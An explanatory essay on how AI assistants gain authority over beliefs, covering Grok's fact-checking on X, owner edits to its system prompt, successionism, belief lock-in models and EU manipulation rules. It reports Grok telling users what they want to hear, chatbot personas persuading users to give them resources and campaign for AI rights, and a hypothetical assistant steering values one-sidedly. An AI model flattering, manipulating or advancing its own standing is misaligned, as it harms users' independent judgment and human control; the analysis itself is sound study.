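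People can also drop beliefs of this kind without hearing an argument against them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to stop classing Pluto as a planet, and schools began to teach that there were eight planets instead of nine. Few of the children or their parents had followed the astronomers' debate. An idea can also lose authority because its best-known defenders die, or because people stop trusting the institution that taught it.

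Retention therefore says little about a source that people can consult whenever they like. A simple formula describes their position better:

average position = p × the source's position + (1 − p) × the person's own opinion

Here p is the share of occasions when she takes the source's word. Suppose her own opinion is 40 on a 0–100 scale, an AI's answers correspond to 70, and she takes its word half the time (p = 0.5). Her average position is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55. The 15-point shift doesn't fade, because she gets the answer again each time the question comes up. But it would disappear as soon as she stopped trusting the AI, unless she had already come to hold the view herself.

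### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. This would be cohort replacement within a profession. Studies have found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. But revolutions are rare, and scientists have much to lose by resisting a theory once it has clearly succeeded. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) instead examines everyday biomedical research, where a famous scientist's views might count for more.

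"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studies 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, half of them at 61 or younger. It maps the small subfields each scientist had worked in during the five years before death, using an algorithm that groups articles by subject and ignores who cites or works with whom. It compares these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. The two sets followed the same trend until the deaths and diverged afterwards, so the deaths are the likely cause of the divergence.

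| Articles in the subfield after the death | Change compared with similar subfields |
|---|---|
| By the dead scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, ranked in the most cited 1% of all articles | +38% |
| By everyone else, ranked in the least cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| By everyone else, citing no earlier work from the subfield | +14% |
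| By everyone else, citing some earlier work from the subfield | −2% (could be chance) |

Within five years, the extra articles by outsiders fully made up for those the former co-authors no longer wrote, so the total amount of work hardly changed. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere, and other scientists cited their articles unusually often. The pattern also held when the scientist died suddenly and had no time to arrange for a successor.

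Few of these scientists had been in a position to keep rivals out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure in her own subfield. After the death of a scientist with an above-average number of citations, outsiders' work grew by about 13%, compared with 4% after the death of a less cited one. Surviving colleagues also seem to have kept some outsiders out, since fewer arrived where former collaborators had influence over grants or journals. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations.

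Planck was right that deaths can change a field, but not in the way he described. The change didn't take a new generation, because the newcomers weren't necessarily young. Nobody inside the subfield had to change their mind, because most of the newcomers had done little or no work in it before. Their results usually didn't overturn what the field believed, though the study counted articles and grants, so it can't show what anyone believed. An authority's presence alone can evidently keep other approaches out of a field, even if the authority doesn't convince anyone or forbid anything.

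Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their numbers even to other sciences, so we can't use their study to estimate how large such an effect would be for public opinion. The study does suggest an unusual way to look for influence, which is to examine what people stop saying once an authority is present.

### Grok as a referee on X

Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to question Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging it in a public reply. It usually answers within seconds, and everyone in the discussion can see the answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

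People also ask AI for judgments as well as facts. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) examined about 183,000 discussions and concluded that users often treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates he should prefer on competence and credibility, and Grok narrowly favored Peter Obi.

In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, the two rates were almost equal (57.9% and 59.3%). Grok may therefore be nearly as good as a single professional, but mainly because professionals often disagree about such posts. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so about one time in seven, people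 using one bot to settle an argument would have got the opposite answer from the other. Grok also did badly when reliable information was scarce, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and 10% gave a verdict with no evidence, so readers mostly have to take Grok's word. The persuasion experiments mostly tested what happens when an AI gives people many specific reasons, whereas a verdict without reasons has to rely much more on the standing of whoever gives it.

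Grok probably has some of this standing because people lack an alternative. X also has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's, but only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about displayed such a note. The rules also prevent Community Notes from displaying a note that says a post is accurate, so someone who doubts a true post can't get confirmation there. She can get it from Grok, which judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, excluding those on which it gave no true or false verdict.

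It is harder to tell how much authority the people who summon Grok really grant it. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests, and it judged about a quarter to be rhetorical or to contain no question. Someone who already thinks a post is nonsense may ask "is this true?" to embarrass its writer. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that 77% of the users in their sample had called on Grok only once and that its answers usually reached small audiences. (The 77% is probably too high, since a sample misses some of each person's other requests.)

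Grok's replies also attracted 8% fewer likes and 38% fewer responses than human replies in the same discussion. Migliarini and colleagues take this to mean that users see Grok as a tool with little social status. But people can accept a source's authority without applauding it or arguing with it, as they usually do with a dictionary. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared 100 corrections, half of them made by calling on Grok. Within a day, 72% of the corrections that people made themselves had drawn a personal attack, while none of those made through Grok had. People may have called on Grok in milder disputes, so this doesn't prove that it calmed anyone down, but it is consistent with users seeing little point in insulting a source that isn't a person.

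Some evidence suggests that Grok discourages people from checking facts, much as a famous scientist seems to discourage outsiders. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project how much people would have contributed to Community Notes without it. In the next three months, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Three months is a short basis for a projection, and something else may have caused the shortfall. But if volunteers do leave because Grok already answers people's questions, fewer people will be there to notice its mistakes. AI systems now also write some of the notes. Their share of the notes that raters found helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January.

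### When a company changes the answers

xAI can change what Grok says without training a new model. Grok's answers depend partly on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and that users don't normally see while they talk with it.

In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which matched Musk's view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that in July of that year Grok's system prompt included instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims it could support.

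The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025).

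So a company can change its assistant's politics in days, but it can't steer every answer precisely. Some of xAI's changes led Grok to make extreme or offensive statements, and the company then reversed those changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) records that on 15 July xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Grok also didn't simply take its owner's side. In the period Renault and colleagues studied, which includes that July, both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

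These tests measured Grok's answers and not its users' opinions. The formula for a trusted source gives a rough idea of what an edit could do to someone who relies on it. The woman whose own opinion is 40 takes an AI's word half the time, and its answers amount to 70. If the company edits them to 30, her average position falls from 55 to

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35.

One edit has moved her 20 points without anyone giving her an argument. If a persuasive conversation moved her 10 points and 14% of that lasted, the lasting shift would be 1.4 points. The edit would also move everyone else who relies on the assistant, at almost no cost to the company. But she probably takes the AI's word far less than half the time on a contested political question, because she also hears about it from friends and newspapers. If she took its word one time in twenty, the edit would move her by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points.

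She might not notice the edit. *Who Controls the Conversation?* points out that users can mistake the effect of hidden instructions for a trait of the model. Someone who gets a different answer to a question they have asked before might also assume that the facts have changed, and sometimes they have. Researchers could date xAI's July edits from a public log, but few people check a log before asking a question.

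The name also stays the same when the company replaces the model behind it, so a new version of Grok starts with whatever trust the old one earned. A scientist can't pass on most of her reputation in this way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of its answers to the opening question, and the two versions' answers differed considerably in content. The audit can't show whether xAI intended this difference.

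In the same audit, Grok was the only system whose answers about guns mirrored what the user had revealed about her views on abortion. Two people on opposite sides could then each ask it privately and be told they were right. That can't settle their dispute, but both might trust it for longer than they would trust a system that sometimes disagreed with them.

The power to edit a trusted source can be useful. Encyclopedias correct their mistakes, and an assistant that nobody could change would keep repeating its errors. But readers can't easily tell a correction from a change made to suit the owner, since both are written in the same confident tone. Readers who suspect the owner can switch to another source. People who asked Grok to check facts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. The difference may have more to do with Musk's reputation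 than with any particular edit. This split limits how many people one company can influence, but it also means that each party may end up with its own fact-checker.

### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

In long conversations about evidence, people seem neither to defer to AI nor to distrust it just because it is AI. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that AI dialogues weakened belief in conspiracy theories about as much when participants thought they were talking with a human expert. Knowing that an AI wrote a fact-check doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive, according to an experiment by Chae and Tewksbury (2026) that Bobek and colleagues cite.

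Which AI wrote something can matter more to readers than the fact that an AI wrote it. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they learned that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they learned that it came from Perplexity. A general label such as "written by AI" would hide this difference because it doesn't tell readers whose AI wrote the fact-check.

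Labels also matter when people want comfort. Several studies have found that people rate a sympathetic message as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, 944 people said whether they would prefer to talk with a human stranger or an AI. They were then randomly assigned to one, knowing which it was, and shared an emotional experience in a five-minute text chat. The AI got higher empathy ratings than the humans only among people who had wanted to talk with an AI. But a language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted one, which suggests that people judged similar messages differently.

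One possible explanation for all of these results is that people who get detailed reasons can judge those reasons, so they have less need to ask who is giving them. A short verdict leaves them little to judge except the source, and sympathy matters less to them if they doubt that anyone means it. However, no single experiment has compared detailed reasons, short verdicts and sympathy, and the studies differ in many other ways. If this explanation is right, authority matters least in the long, fact-filled conversations that researchers have studied most, and more in the quick answers that people get every day.

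### A month of daily conversations

Using AI might itself lead people to rely on it more. In another part of their research, conducted with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything at all. At the start and the end, the 981 people in the final data said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could choose both.

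| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI: start | End | Would choose a human: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all participants, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how people would have changed without it, but its results can be compared across conversation topics. Personal and free conversations made people more willing to turn to AI than non-personal ones did, even after the researchers adjusted for different starting points. Only personal conversations clearly made people less likely to choose a human.

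The last row is the most relevant to authority. After four weeks of non-personal conversations with an AI, people were no more inclined to bring their personal problems to one than before. Trust didn't seem to spread by itself from one part of life to another, although a common worry is that someone who gets good answers about a rash or a tax form will go on to trust the same AI about everything else. A month may be too short for trust to spread, however, and being willing to confide in an AI isn't the same as believing what it says about a war.

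Reliance may also grow for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. People whose AI more often validated their feelings or expressed more affection were more likely to choose an AI at the end. This correlation may not be causal, because people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have drawn such replies from it. If it is causal, an agreeable assistant could gain authority faster than an accurate one.

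In the five-minute experiments, 70.1% of people who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. The effect also appeared among people who had initially wanted a human. But the alternative was a stranger, and most people with a serious problem can turn to somebody they know. In the month-long study, where the alternative was simply "a human", far more people chose the human.

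There are other reasons for caution about the month-long study. It enrolled 2,539 people, but most dropped out or didn't follow the instructions closely enough to count. Participants reported whom they would turn to, and nobody checked their actual behavior. Even in the group that changed most, fewer than half would choose an AI for personal issues, and nearly three-quarters would still choose a human. This is well short of Barnes's trusted assistant, which half of its users would consult instead of their friends.

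Survey answers about AI are easy to over-read. In September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true" when asked to check a claim. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, a range that includes the real figure of 51.4%. People may have a good sense of how Grok behaves, but that range was also the middle one of seven options, which someone with no idea might well choose.

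A source's authority shows most clearly when it contradicts another source. A patient who says she trusts both her doctor and her chatbot hasn't said which she would follow if the doctor prescribed a drug and the chatbot advised against it. Researchers could give people conflicting answers from an AI, a newspaper and an expert, see which answer they act on, and repeat the test after a year of ordinary AI use. Some of the AI's answers would need to be wrong, because people who follow it only when it is right may be checking its answers.

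## Successionism: how a belief that favours AI could spread and become fixed

Successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or acceptable, differs from most mistaken beliefs people might pick up from an AI, because acting on it means giving up the power to reverse the decision. A country can ban psedychelics again if it regrets legalizing them, but it may not be able to take back its courts and army after handing them to AI systems.

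Successionism covers two claims. The first is that AI systems should steer the future instead of humans. The second is that a world with AI systems and no people could be as good as ours, or better. A person can hold one without the other. Someone might want incorruptible AI judges because she cares about humans, while someone who thinks AI systems could lead wonderful lives might still want people to stay in charge. The claim about control is milder and probably easier to accept, and it could reduce human control even if it spread without the other.

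There seem to be no good figures on how many people hold either view. For AI to spread successionism until it became fixed, several things would have to happen, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Some people argue publicly for successionism or for ideas close to it | Observed, but not counted |
| Conversations with AI change what people think about new questions | Observed in experiments on other subjects |
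| Popular models share many views about the world | Observed in questionnaires given to models |
| Models and their users strengthen each other's beliefs | Simulated; data from real use are suggestive |
| AI keeps ideas going that harm the people who hold them | Conjectured |
| Successionism becomes fixed in a whole society | Conjectured |

### Why the view may appeal to people

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. One reason he gives is that thinking about AI is painful, and successionism could relieve that pain. People who build AI have usually heard that it could be disastrous, yet they want to see themselves as good. Others dread extinction, or expect AI to make their skills and achievements irrelevant. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the last few centuries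 that technology generally makes life better.

Holding these thoughts together is uncomfortable, and psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance. An idea that relieves the discomfort has an advantage over rival ideas, whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves it by presenting AI as humanity's worthy heir. On this view, the people building AI are heroes, the future will be good, and there is nothing to grieve over.

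Nobody has to invent successionism from scratch, because it can draw on ideas that are already familiar:

- **Moral progress.** People have learned to care about other races and other species, so refusing to care about AI can look like one more prejudice.
- **Parenthood.** The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, compares AI to children whom parents guide but do not control.
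- **Human failings.** If people are cruel and ruin the planet, their replacement seems less tragic, or even fair.
- **Inevitability.** If AI will take over anyway, people can only choose whether it happens sooner or later.

Some people who hold one of these ideas do not want AI to replace humanity, and the first idea has a good record. The combination is therefore harder to resist than a bare proposal to end the human species.

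Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people socially close to AI development, and to grow as more powerful systems approach. Researchers could test this by asking AI developers and people in other technical jobs the same survey questions every year. But even if successionism were more common among developers, that wouldn't prove him right, because developers may know more about AI, or people who like the idea of an AI successor may be more likely to become developers.

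### Do the reasons for a belief's appeal count against it?

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and several readers objected that he explained why people believe it before answering the arguments for it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called this bad form and pointed out that one could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk. Each side can explain the other's opinions psychologically without learning whether its own are wrong. Another reader cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. A third wondered whether near-certainty of doom is also comforting, because further bad news hurts less and nobody is to blame for failing to prevent the disaster.

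These objections seem right as far as they go. Explaining why an idea is comforting doesn't show that it is false. If it did, such explanations would discredit nearly everything people believe, including beliefs they worked out carefully.

Kulveit replied that ethics and the long-term future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He expects people to adopt theories there that suit what they already believe. He added that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, but he gives no count to support this impression.

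His account may be more useful for predicting how popular the view will become than for judging whether it is correct. If an idea would spread equally well whether true or false, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true. The same applies to the opposite idea, that humans will always deserve to be in charge, since most people would find it comforting.

Some arguments for successionism deserve an answer on their merits. One reader argued that if humanity is likely to destroy itself eventually, even without AI, building powerful AI at least gives some form of intelligence a chance of surviving. Others worry that AI systems might be able to suffer and that humans, still in control, might treat them terribly. That worry is a reason to treat AI systems well and to find out what they can feel, and humanity can do both without disappearing.

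Kulveit's main answer is that the decision can wait. People could become much wiser, individually and together, and choosing to hand over to AI after long reflection would be very different from drifting into it. He also warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in ethics, since an AI that gets better at winning arguments about its own rights hasn't shown that it deserves them. One reader thought the argument for waiting conceded too much, because most people would not want their descendants to dwindle away even after humanity had become as wise as it could be.

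### How an idea gets from conversations into a culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution explain cultural change by variation, transmission and selection. People come up with new ideas, pass some on, and keep some while dropping others. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Brinkmann and colleagues extended this account in 2023 to "machine culture", in which machines also generate, transmit and select elements of culture.

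*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how AI takes part in each process. Generative AI produces new stories and arguments. Language models pass on knowledge that people once got from each other, and recommendation systems affect whom people hear from. People in turn select AI systems by choosing which ones to keep using.

Successionism could spread by the same process even if nobody wanted humanity replaced. An assistant might suggest a new argument that AI systems deserve a say in government (variation), repeat it to many users (transmission), and come to use it more often because users respond well to it (selection).

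*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) uses a transmission experiment and a simulation to show that human populations can understand, pass on and preserve problem-solving strategies that machines discovered. This happens only under certain conditions, one of which is that the strategies are not too hard to learn and teach. People can check whether a strategy solves the problem, but they have no comparable test for a moral view, so it might spread less reliably, or it might spread just as well when it is wrong.

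Kulveit thinks selection also acts on the characters that chatbots play. Where nobody moderates them, a character that claims to be conscious, forms a bond with its user or makes the user feel protective will get more of the user's time and help. He gives the "spiral" personas of 2025 as an example and says some personas of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Such personas tend to talk about partnership between humans and AI and about grand theories of history. Companies work against this by training their assistants to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious.

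These accounts make it plausible that some users spread a chatbot's messages, but they are weak evidence for anything larger. Kulveit's essay contains no transcripts and doesn't count the people involved. Public posts come only from people who chose to post, some of whom may be playing a role or have told the chatbot to talk that way. For a persona to reproduce, a user also has to pass on something that makes another person's chatbot behave similarly. The essay gives no figures on how often this works, so comparing a persona to a living thing that multiplies is still conjecture.

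### What models express, and where their dialogues drift

If AI does spread views about its own place in the world, the effect will depend on what those views are. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six companies. One measures how good, safe, enticing and alive respondents believe the world is. On average, the models scored lower on all four scales than a sample of 5,171 people, most of them American. The other has 42 questions about human nature, truth, morality and similar subjects, with 119 possible positions, and the models agreed on about half of these.

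This adds to the evidence that different companies' models have similar leanings. But the positions they shared give successionism little support. The models' answers described people as equal and interdependent, favoured cooperation and harmony with nature, and were optimistic about the worth of life. Their gloomier picture of the world may come from the later stages of training. Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of the four scales before those stages and below it afterwards. It was the only model the researchers could compare in this way, so others may differ.

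Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages with no set task, then repeated the questionnaires with the whole conversation still in context. Seven models had these conversations, but one declined the questionnaires. The other six became more inclined than before to say that nature is conscious and that truth and morality are relative, and less inclined to explain the world mechanically. Four of the seven drifted into meditative, spiritual exchanges, a pattern Anthropic had earlier found in its Claude models and called the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

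Someone who thinks nature is conscious may find it easier to believe that a machine is, so one could see this as drift towards ideas that favour AI. But moral relativism would make it harder to argue that AI objectively deserves to replace us. The models' answers about whether the world is good and safe also moved closer to those of humans. The questionnaires did not cover succession, and the opening instructions for the dialogues accounted for part of the shift.

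The drift also lasted only as long as the conversation stayed in the model's context, because talking does not change the underlying model. Later models could acquire the drift if people published such dialogues and developers trained on them. No people took part in the dialogues, so the study provides no evidence that a model drifts in the same way when it talks with a person, or that the person's views drift too.

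### When a culture no longer depends on people

Harmful ideas have always spread, but the harm they do to their own followers has limited them. An idea that stops its followers from having children, for example, has to keep winning converts to survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. Successionism in its strongest form would face the same problem if only humans could keep it going.

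That limit weakens if AI systems can also carry a culture. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people lose influence over culture as AI replaces human labour and thinking in it, much as they do over the economy and the state. Until now, songs, stories and moral codes have depended on people to make, repeat and enjoy them. If AI systems write much of what other AI systems read and recommend, a story can spread without appealing to people or benefiting them.

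Nobody has observed this happening to a whole culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But a society whose institutions stopped serving its people might also get worse at building data centres, and the process might stall while people could still reverse it.

It isn't obvious why people would hand over so much of their culture if doing so hurt them collectively. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, offer a possible reason, based on a simulation of how skills pass from one generation to the next. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few lucky or inventive ones do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. It follows from the model's formula that the best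 performer improves each generation by an average of

β × (ln N + 0.58) − α

Here α is how far a typical attempt falls short, β is how widely the attempts vary, and N is the number of people. Variation leads to progress because it produces the rare learner who surpasses the model.

In the main simulation, getting advice from AI reduced α by 20% and β by 5%. Letting AI do the work reduced both by half. Suppose that without AI the shortfall is 8 points and the gain from variety (the first part of the formula) is 12:

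| Use of AI | Shortfall | Gain from variety | Progress per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| For advice | 6.4 | 11.4 | 5 |
| To do the work | 4 | 6 | 2 |

People who let AI do the work have the smallest shortfall, so others see them doing well and imitate them. In the simulation, this habit replaced the other ways of using AI, even though it slowed everyone's progress. Populations that used AI for advice started out behind but were ahead after 18 generations. Zhong and colleagues assumed the sizes of these effects. Their model is about skills, but something similar could happen with moral thinking. If each person gets a better-worded opinion by asking an AI, fewer people will work out an unusual opinion of their own, and a society that has begun to accept successionism will have fewer alternatives to choose from.

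### More faithful copies of an ideology

An ideology also changes as people pass it on, because children reject parts of what their parents teach them and converts misunderstand parts of what they learn. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes argues that persuasive AI would prevent much of this change, since it could teach an ideology accurately and keep followers from leaving. Whether an idea was true would then matter less to how well it spread, and the ideologies with the most aggressive recruitment would gain the most.

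Whether a movement grows or shrinks can depend on how many children keep their parents' beliefs. Suppose that the followers of an ideology have on average one child each (two per couple), that 60% of the children keep the ideology, and that every ten followers win two converts. Each generation is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 times the size of the last, and after five generations the movement is about a third of its original size. If AI tutors raised the share of children who stay to 95%, each generation would be 1.15 times the size of the last, and the movement would about double over the same period with the same conversion rate.

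Many parents might want such a tutor. Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. Fear of other people's persuasive AI would give parents another reason to control what their children hear. Barnes also fears authoritarian governments that nobody can remove, in addition to the isolated groups of her worst case.

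In such a world, groups that taught their children to distrust AI would be well protected against successionism, while a group that adopted it would have little chance of hearing objections. In one of Barnes's scenarios, people seriously misjudge whether AI systems are sentient, in either direction, because they rely on science fiction and emotionally compelling demonstrations.

Zhong and colleagues argue that groups that use AI only for advice can prosper and spread the habit to others if the boundaries between groups are strong. Some separation could therefore preserve variety, but complete isolation would stop groups from learning from each other's mistakes. Neither work establishes how much separation would be best. Barnes's claims are predictions, and nobody has tested whether children taught by AI stay closer to their parents' views.

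### How feedback could fix a belief in place

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues) gives the most precise account of how a belief could become impossible to change. In its mathematical model, an AI and a group of users all estimate an unknown quantity, and each user has her own evidence. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each user treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts her evidence twice. The AI then learns from her strengthened opinion, and the process repeats.

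Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI's. If the AI becomes one unit more confident for no good reason, each user becomes λ₂ units more confident, and the AI takes back λ₁ × λ₂ from each of them. After one round trip, the original unit has become

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this is more than 1, confidence feeds on itself and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the users' own evidence wins in the end. With 100 users and equal weights on both sides:

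| Weight each side gives the other | Confidence after one round trip | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | The right answer |
| 0.1 | 1 | The right answer, but with too much confidence on the way |
| 0.2 | 4 | A wrong answer |

The low threshold isn't necessarily alarming, because "wrong" here means any answer that isn't exactly right. The group gets stuck near what its earliest evidence suggested, and that could be far from the truth or only slightly off.

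The weights should also shrink as the number of users grows, as the researchers acknowledge. If an AI with a million users takes their average opinion, λ₁ is one millionth and the formula reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires each user to trust the AI's belief more than her own. Many people might do that on a medical question, but probably far fewer would do so on the question of whether humanity should have a future.

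The model also leaves out conversations between users. The researchers note that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from imitating people, could move a group's beliefs back towards the truth. A question like successionism may lack some of that protection, because no measurement can show that humanity ought to continue. A person's evidence would be mostly her own moral intuitions, and years of conversation with AI might have changed those too.

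The researchers then simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarized those opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people converged on an extreme view. On one of the other topics, they started out divided, with an average near the middle of the scale, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to one end. But the simulated people were all copies of one model, were instructed how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence. Real people differ from each other far more and can leave the conversation.

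The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had on a website offering free access to ChatGPT's models. Among the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, the variety in users' messages fell after each of the three switches to a new GPT version for which the data allowed a test.

Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions were released, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. New versions differ in many ways besides being trained on more recent human writing, and any of those differences might change what people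 ask about.

AI companies could test the hypothesis much better by randomly giving some users a model that had learned from recent conversations and others a model that had not. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some participants. To learn anything about successionism, the companies or researchers would also have to ask people directly, every year, whether they would accept a future in which humans no longer made the important decisions.

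## Rules and safeguards against AI manipulation, and what they leave out

Governments and AI companies have adopted rules against manipulation by AI, mostly to prevent deception, abuse and injury. A hypothetical case helps show how those rules would apply to a slow change in a population's values.

Suppose a popular assistant argues, whenever the subject comes up, that adult children have no special duty to look after their parents. All its claims are true. It doesn't flatter or frighten anyone, and its users know they are talking with an AI and can stop whenever they like. But it never mentions the best opposing arguments. Millions of people have such conversations over ten years, and by the end far fewer of them think they owe their parents any care.

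### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which work without people being aware of them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament then pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques.

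The European Commission has published guidelines on the ban and reads it narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. Four conditions must hold at once:

| Condition | The assistant that argues about parents |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, provides or uses the AI system in the EU | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably not met, because its arguments are open and true |
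| These techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful |
| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful, and very hard to prove |

An AI system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data can break the law even if no one intended it to manipulate people.

The assistant's greatest legal risk is what it leaves out. The Commission says lawful persuasion includes giving people relevant and accurate information and being open about the system's objectives. Its guidelines also cite a consumer-law ruling by the EU's highest court that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. In one of the Commission's examples, an app that teaches languages with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and users freely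 agree. A regulator could argue that users who agreed to hear the assistant's advice had not agreed to hear only one side of the case.

Harm would be harder to establish. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and wider harm to society may compound these. To judge how serious a harm is, a regulator can consider how many people it affects, how it builds up over time and whether it is reversible. But the effect on individuals must be significant in each case.

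A slow shift can do a lot of damage without meeting that requirement. Suppose 20 million users each have a frail parent, and 10% of them would refuse to help even without the assistant's influence. If the assistant raises that share to 10.5%, 100,000 more parents go without help. But 2.1 million users refuse in total, so the odds are 20 to 1 that the assistant made no difference to any given refusal, and hardly any parent could show that it was to blame. Governments face a similar problem with air pollution, and they limit the pollutant without first working out whose illness it caused.

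Everyone agrees that lung disease is bad, though. Some of those 100,000 people may be right to refuse, for instance because their parents beat them as children. A regulator would have to take a side on the question the assistant was arguing about to call the overall change harmful.

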